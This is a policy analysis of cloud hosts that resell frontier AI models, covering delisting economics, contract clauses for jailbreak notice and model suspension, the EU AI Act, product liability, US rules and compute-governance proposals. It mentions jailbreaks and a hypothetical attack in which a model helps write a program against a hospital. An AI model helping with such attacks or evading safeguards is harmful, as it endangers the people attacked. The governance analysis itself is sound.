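In a hypothetical case, customers spend $10 billion a year on one developer's models through a host. The host keeps 20%, or $2 billion, after paying the developer and running the servers. The host's testers find a serious weakness, and the host considers delisting the models for the three months a repair will take.

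| Effect over three months | Hypothetical amount |
|---|---|
| Profit from reselling the models | $500 million |
| Profit the host keeps because 60% of that spending moves to other models in its catalogue | $300 million |
| Profit lost on other cloud services as some customers leave | $100 million |
| Cost of delisting (500 − 300 + 100) | $300 million |
| Expected cost of staying, with a 1% chance of an attack that costs the host $5 billion | $50 million |

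The host loses six times as much by delisting as it expects to lose by staying. Delisting would pay only if the chance of such an attack were above 6% ($300 million ÷ $5 billion).

Other people would bear most of the damage from an attack. If it cost them $45 billion on top of the host's $5 billion, the total expected loss would be $500 million, which is more than the host would lose by delisting. But the host has little financial reason to count other people's losses, especially when its standard terms require customers to cover claims against it.

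Delisting also prevents less harm when the developer sells through several clouds. If half of the attackers moved to another host, delisting would prevent only $250 million of the expected loss. The first host would bear the full cost of delisting for half the benefit, and its competitors would gain the customers.

Delisting a model doesn't cancel the developer's computing contract, so that contract needs a separate calculation. Suppose the developer also rents $10 billion of servers a year from the host. AI companies pay AWS, Microsoft and Google a margin of more than 30% on computing, according to Fortune, so the host would earn about $3 billion a year. The developer can't easily back out of spending it has already committed to, but it can place new orders elsewhere. If the host lost a fifth of this business for one year, it would lose another $600 million in profit. Delisting would then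 make financial sense only if the chance of an attack exceeded 18%.

A host's equity stake in a developer can outweigh both contracts. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $190 billion in mid-2026, so if a delisting reduced their value by 1%, Amazon would lose $1.9 billion on paper. The stake also gives Amazon a reason to prevent disasters. If an attack that used Claude cut the value of the shares by 20%, Amazon would lose $38 billion, so a 1% chance of such an attack is an expected loss of $380 million. An investor in this position wants to fix the weakness, but would much prefer to do so without telling the market.

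Competing models have the opposite effect. Amazon has Nova, Google has Gemini, and Microsoft trains its own models. If customers switched to one of those, the host would keep the share it had been paying to the developer, and might profit from the delisting. That makes it easier for a host to act, though its motives become harder to trust. Parler claimed that AWS had cut it off to favour Twitter (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). An AI developer could make a stronger claim of this kind, since Amazon, for example, competes directly with Anthropic.

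### Developers can't easily leave

The calculation above may understate a host's power, because it assumes that a developer can switch to another host. Very few companies can supply gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic has also adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium chips, and would have to rework and retest it for chips from Nvidia or Google.

A company that loses its host can struggle to replace it quickly. Nearly two weeks after AWS removed Parler, the company had only a bare-bones website through a Russian-owned service. Parler needed ordinary web servers, which are much easier to find than hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

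Anthropic found another large supplier in May 2026, when it agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Musk's SpaceX. xAI had built it to train Grok but couldn't use all of its capacity, while Anthropic had more users than its computers could serve. The deal is evidence that a developer can reduce its dependence on the big clouds. But Anthropic had to rent from the owner of a competing model, and it was short of capacity even with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers. A host would therefore put pressure on Anthropic if it threatened to delay its next delivery of chips.

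The same threat would matter little to xAI, which has its own data centres. But a host could still make it harder for xAI to reach customers. Banks and government agencies often prefer to buy through a cloud company whose security they have already approved, and almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Losing one of three hosts would therefore hurt a developer even if every customer could still get its models elsewhere.

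Hosts would have the most power if they all acted at once. But competitors that agree to refuse a supplier risk breaking competition law. They could more safely share test results and then decide separately whether to refuse.

On balance, hosts can make a developer fix a fault, but they are unlikely to use their most severe options unless the public or a government pressures them. They have the best chance of success before a model goes on sale, when no customers depend on it and a delay does relatively little harm. Microsoft acted at that stage with Grok 4, although it later settled for warnings and filters.

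### Contract terms that would make these options usable

A better contract would make it easier for the host to act and harder for either company to dispute their respective rights in an emergency. The FTC staff's findings suggest that hosts could negotiate such terms.

The host could test each major model before listing it. The developer would give the host a working copy, with its classifiers, perhaps 20 working days before release. The host could switch off the classifiers for testing, and could also see the developer's own results. The host's testers would have to work separately from the team that builds its competing models. The contract should let the host list the model late without penalty. If both companies must approve a model, the server software should require a signature from each.

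**Notice of incidents.** A safety clause could require the developer to tell the host about serious jailbreaks, stolen weights and failed safeguards within two business days, a deadline borrowed from OpenAI's share agreement with Amazon. It should cover failures on the developer's other platforms and during training. The host would have to give the developer the same notice, and both would remain free to inform a government testing centre.

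The deadline for a fix should depend on the severity of the problem. For example, a developer might have 24 hours to temporarily block a critical jailbreak and 30 days to repair a minor one. Anthropic's draft severity scale could supply the levels if someone independent did the scoring. If the developer missed a deadline, the host could add its own filter without asking permission, then close the model to new customers.

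The companies would agree in advance on the grounds for suspending a model: a confirmed weakness above a certain level, a missed deadline, false test results, or a refusal to give access. If they disagreed about a finding, an outside laboratory would try to reproduce it within a few days, and the host could restrict the most dangerous uses in the meantime. The host would keep an earlier version available where possible so that customers' products kept working.

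The contract should also state that a suspension on these grounds doesn't breach the computing agreement or cancel an investment, such as the $35 billion Amazon has yet to invest in OpenAI. Without that protection, either company could extend a dispute over one unsafe model to the whole partnership, and the host's managers would have a strong reason to keep selling the model.

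## What do law and policy proposals ask of a host?

Unlike a contract, a law can impose duties on a host without its consent, but the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States impose few. They place most of their duties on the company that trained the model, and the host is involved mainly because that company needs its help to comply.

### Which role in the EU AI Act fits a host?

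The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives companies duties according to their role. It distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, from an AI system, an application that usually contains a model. The table paraphrases four definitions from the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3* of the Act.

| Role | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | Anthropic, for Claude |
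| Downstream provider | Provides an AI system that has a model built into it | A software company that sells a hiring tool based on Claude |
| Distributor | Makes an AI system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer | A reseller of the hiring tool |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes | A bank that screens job applicants with the tool |

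AWS isn't the provider of Claude, because it neither developed the model nor sells it under Amazon's name. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) still treats a developer as the provider when it uploads its model to another company's online repository. The Commission also counts a model's first release through a cloud service as placing it on the market, so Anthropic would have a provider's duties even if it launched a model only on Bedrock.

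A repository is an imperfect comparison, since it only stores files, while AWS runs Claude and charges for the answers. But the EU AI Act's definition of a provider depends on who developed the model and whose name is on it, and AWS changes neither by running it. The European Commission wants each case assessed on its facts. Its *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

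The Act's definition of "distributor" covers only AI systems, though the word seems to fit a host. Its definition of "making available on the market" also covers models, so legislators could have included them in the distributor definition too. On a literal reading, a host that sells access to a bare model makes it available in the EU without filling any of the four roles.

AWS would have more duties if a court decided that Bedrock supplies an AI system. The Act defines a system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A server that runs Claude behind classifiers arguably fits. AWS might then be a distributor, but a distributor's specific duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or lending. For those systems, a distributor must check that the provider has completed the required paperwork, and hold back any system it has reason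 to think breaks the rules. Claude isn't high-risk merely because someone could build such a tool with it. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 25 of the Act may also apply to hosts. It requires a company that supplies services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. AWS could be such a supplier to the company selling the hiring tool, in which case it would have to sign an agreement but wouldn't have to check Anthropic's safety claims.

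AWS has other roles in other parts of its business. Amazon is the provider of its own Nova models and a deployer when its staff use an AI system at work. It would be a downstream provider if it built Claude into an assistant and sold that under the Amazon name.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

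Under this rule, a host can add a safety prompt or a filter without taking over the developer's legal duties. Microsoft's compulsory safety prompt for Grok involved no training, and a filter that runs beside a model doesn't alter the model.

When a customer fine-tunes a model on a host's servers, it is less clear who made the modification. The customer chooses the training examples, but AWS holds the copy of the weights. The Commission noted that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this, and gave fine-tuning through an API as an example. The question will rarely matter for now, because few customers can afford anything near a third of the computation used to train the original model.

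### What the Commission can do about a hosted model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. These powers apply to the provider, which for Claude on Bedrock is Anthropic.

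However, Anthropic can't comply on Bedrock without AWS. If the Commission required it to withdraw a Claude model from the EU, Anthropic could shut down its own service, but only AWS could switch off the copy on Bedrock. AWS would probably cooperate, as it did when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic would still be wise to have a contract that obliges AWS to act, because otherwise it could be fined for a model it couldn't withdraw.

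Anthropic's continuing duties under the EU AI Act raise the same difficulty. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has the high-impact capabilities that can create systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. On Bedrock, AWS controls that infrastructure and any stored traffic that might reveal an incident.

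The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules, but a provider may count them towards its duty to reduce risk. Anthropic could therefore rely on classifiers that AWS runs. A careful provider would want evidence that the classifiers were running, so the Act may lead providers to demand more information from hosts than they do now. The Act doesn't oblige a host to volunteer that information if the host has none of the roles it defines.

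### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could affect hosts more directly. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a Claude model released earlier would generally remain under the old rules.

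The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, including software developers. It also covers the makers of defective components, and its definition of a component includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. Bedrock seems to fit this definition when a product calls Claude through it. If AWS ran the wrong version of a safety filter and this made a medical product dangerous, an injured patient could argue that AWS had supplied a defective component. The case against AWS would be harder to make if the fault lay in Claude's training.

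A host could also be liable as an importer if it was the first to bring a foreign developer's model to the EU market. A distributor is liable only if the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within one month. These rules could matter for an open-weight model from a developer with no European office. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but AWS charges for running open-weight models, so it couldn't easily rely on that exemption for its own service.

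The directive would still do little for the hospital in the earlier example, whose network a Bedrock customer's user attacked with Claude's help, because it compensates only individuals. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A patient hurt when the hospital's machines failed might have a claim, but the court would have to accept that writing the attack program was a defect in Claude or the programming assistant. The company that built the assistant couldn't avoid such a claim through its terms of service, although AWS and its customers could agree between themselves who would ultimately bear much of the cost.

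A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which would help a patient who doesn't know how the assistant worked. But by then AWS may have deleted the conversation or never stored it.

### American laws mostly cover developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any developer the law covers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Amazon would have these duties for any model of its own above the threshold, but hosting Claude doesn't make it subject to them. If AWS discovered a dangerous failure of Claude on Bedrock, it could report the failure to California, as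 any member of the public could.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by directly regulating cloud companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to do so, and keep records. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the resources those customers were using. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 left these duties out.

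New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates the developers of frontier models. Like SB 53, it doesn't make a company responsible for another developer's model merely because the company sells access to it.

### The federal plan to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. They would also have had to report foreigners who used their servers to train very large models. The government could have told a company to restrict an account, or customers from a whole country, after a pattern of malicious hacking.

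The department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove the government's authority to require them.

Even a final rule might not have covered Bedrock's ordinary service. The 2021 order applied to cloud products on which customers can run software that is not predefined. A company that rents a bare server can run its own software, but a Bedrock customer who sends prompts to Claude is using a model that AWS has already installed. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack is more likely to be prompting a model like this than renting a bare server.

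### The White House accord

The newest American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies that develop and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of control. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment
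- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Trump AI accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but their companies didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. That doesn't prove that either company rejected the terms.

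The accord therefore covers the developers of Claude, GPT and Grok, but of the three main hosts that sell these models, only Google, which hosts Claude, signed it. Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord leaves open whether hosting another company's model counts as "deploying" it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These could still define what a host should do, and governments could later write them into law.

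### When the government is the customer

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to remove Anthropic's limits on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted "all lawful use". After talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

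Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude for the military, but could still use it for other customers.

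In March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon followed the ban but kept Claude available for work unrelated to the department. A host may find that distinction hard to apply, because it can't easily tell whether a contractor's request concerns a fighter aircraft or the staff payroll. The National Law Review warned that contractors themselves couldn't be sure whether the ban covered an accounting tool that only indirectly supported a defence contract, and that some might give up Claude altogether.

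Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two laws. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that this didn't describe a company enforcing limits in good faith.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the ban under the other law, two to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they considered its motives irrelevant under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,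 arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review, and it could ask the full court to rehear the case.

The ruling could also expose hosts to designation. The National Law Review argues that on the majority's reading the government could designate an online software company simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. AWS has much broader rights to suspend customers, and it runs filters that change what a hosted model will do. If it enforced a developer's limits against the Defense Department, it could risk designation itself. The department would still have to find a significant risk and show that no milder measure was reasonably available, so ordinary enforcement wouldn't automatically lead to a ban.

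A host that offers many models can also make one developer's limits less effective. If Anthropic refuses a use, a government agency may be able to choose a more permissive model through the same cloud account, so the refusal keeps Anthropic's model out of the work but doesn't necessarily prevent the work.

### The case for making cloud companies check developers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for giving cloud companies legal duties. It proposes that compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for AI, help governments regulate developers. Banks already do similar work when they check customers' identities and look for laundered money, as do airlines when they keep passenger records and refuse to board some people.

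Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules. Their proposal covers companies that rent out servers for large training runs and deployments. Their definition excludes services that offer ready-made models, but they note that the same tasks could help if governments chose to regulate those services. The first three columns of the table summarise the proposal, and the last applies it to Bedrock, based on how AWS runs the service.

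| Task | What the host of rented servers would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues | On a managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect weights, data and buildings from thieves | Feasible against ordinary attackers, but not against well-funded experts | Similar, and the host itself holds a copy of the weights |
| Keep records | Record who uses how much computing power | Highly feasible, and partly done already for billing | Easy for accounts and usage; keeping prompts is much more intrusive |
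| Verify | Check identities, recognise large training runs and estimate their size | Likely feasible, but the host can't check training data or safety tests without seeing private code or data | The host knows which model it runs and can test it, but can't see how the developer trained it |
| Enforce | Limit or end a customer's access | Easy for a whole account, but not yet for one particular model | The host can cut off an account or remove a single model |

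The estimate of a training run's size is simple arithmetic:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, which is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, above the 10²⁶ at which the Biden order required a report. On the same assumptions, about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold. A host can't overlook a customer of that size, because it has to reserve and bill for the chips.

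A developer might try to avoid notice by splitting its training among several hosts. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation used, a developer would need more than ten large hosts to keep each share below it, and there are hardly that many. This argument is weaker if developers learn to make dangerous models with less computation. In a later paper from 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using training computation as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of risk in itself.

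Hosts could check more if developers could prove facts about their work without revealing the underlying data. Heim and colleagues hoped that secure chips would let a developer show that it had run a required safety test. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, a later step in this direction, proves which model wrote an answer but does not show how the developer trained or tested the model.

The researchers acknowledged that enforcement needed new laws. In 2024 the US government could use emergency powers against foreign customers, but no law clearly allowed it to make a cloud company stop an American developer's training run. They wanted rules on when a developer may use large amounts of computing power, formal channels between hosts and regulators, and a way for developers to appeal.

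### Privacy

A host that reports on its customers may damage their trust, particularly abroad. Heim and colleagues themselves note that the US government used orders under a surveillance law to gain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The 2024 federal proposal drew further objections because it covered every foreign customer, including those with no interest in frontier AI. An advisory committee on telecommunications security had said that such broad checks created a privacy problem and were ineffective against hackers.

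Heim and colleagues reply that their own scheme would cover only a few large companies. A host could use information it already collects, such as the number of chips rented and the hours of use, and report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could report customers in an allied country to their own government instead of the US government.

This is a good answer for training runs, which reveal little about any individual, but it works less well for Bedrock. A host can't recognise a cyberattack from the number of prompts alone, and the text of those prompts may include medical records or legal advice. The same four tasks therefore intrude much more on privacy when a host carries them out for the use of a model. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduce the intrusion, but only by relying on customers to investigate themselves.

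### Competition between hosts and developers

New duties can also favour the largest companies. AWS can afford a department that checks customers, while a small cloud company may not. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme could concentrate power among the biggest hosts. They expect the effect to be limited, because the scheme would cover only companies able to support runs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They also suggest that public bodies publish standards and free tools for smaller companies.

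Some hosts also train their own models, and their conflict of interest is harder to resolve. A host that measures a rival's training run learns how much computing power the rival's next model needs and roughly when it may appear. Separate teams could limit the problem, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that the teams stayed separate. Hosts would also need to compare records to catch a developer that split its training among them, and sharing customer information can breach competition law.

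A host may also be too close to a developer to police it. Heim and colleagues name Amazon's ties to Anthropic and Microsoft's to OpenAI, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both partners profit from rapid progress. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has grown greatly since that warning. The researchers propose closer outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections, and rules to keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest using competition law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. These remedies would require governments to inspect the hosts, so using hosts as inspectors would save governments less work than it first seems.

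### Should private companies have this power?

A few cloud companies could end up deciding who may build or use advanced AI. They don't answer to voters, and their standard contracts let them act on suspicion. A developer cut off by mistake could lose months while it looked for other servers. Governments might also press hosts to do things that the governments couldn't lawfully do themselves. The Pentagon dispute lends some support to this worry, because the government used its supply chain powers against a company for refusing to allow two uses of its model.

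Hosts already have much discretion to cut off customers, as AWS showed when it cut off Parler. A law could limit this discretion by stating what counts as a violation, what evidence a host needs, and how a customer can appeal. Heim and colleagues want the government to make the rules and hosts to apply them, as banks do when they freeze accounts under sanctions law.

This reply is persuasive for duties that leave little to judgement, such as confirming a customer's identity, counting the chips the host rents out, or refusing to run a model that a regulator has formally banned. It is less persuasive for deciding whether a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, since Anthropic and the US government couldn't agree on that even after studying the same finding. A law could instead require the host to preserve its evidence and notify a public testing body, and let the host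 restrict the model for a few days while that body decides.

Developers could also avoid national rules by moving their training to countries that require less of cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments sell advanced chips only to countries that apply similar rules, but they concede that this could hurt the American chip industry and depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips.
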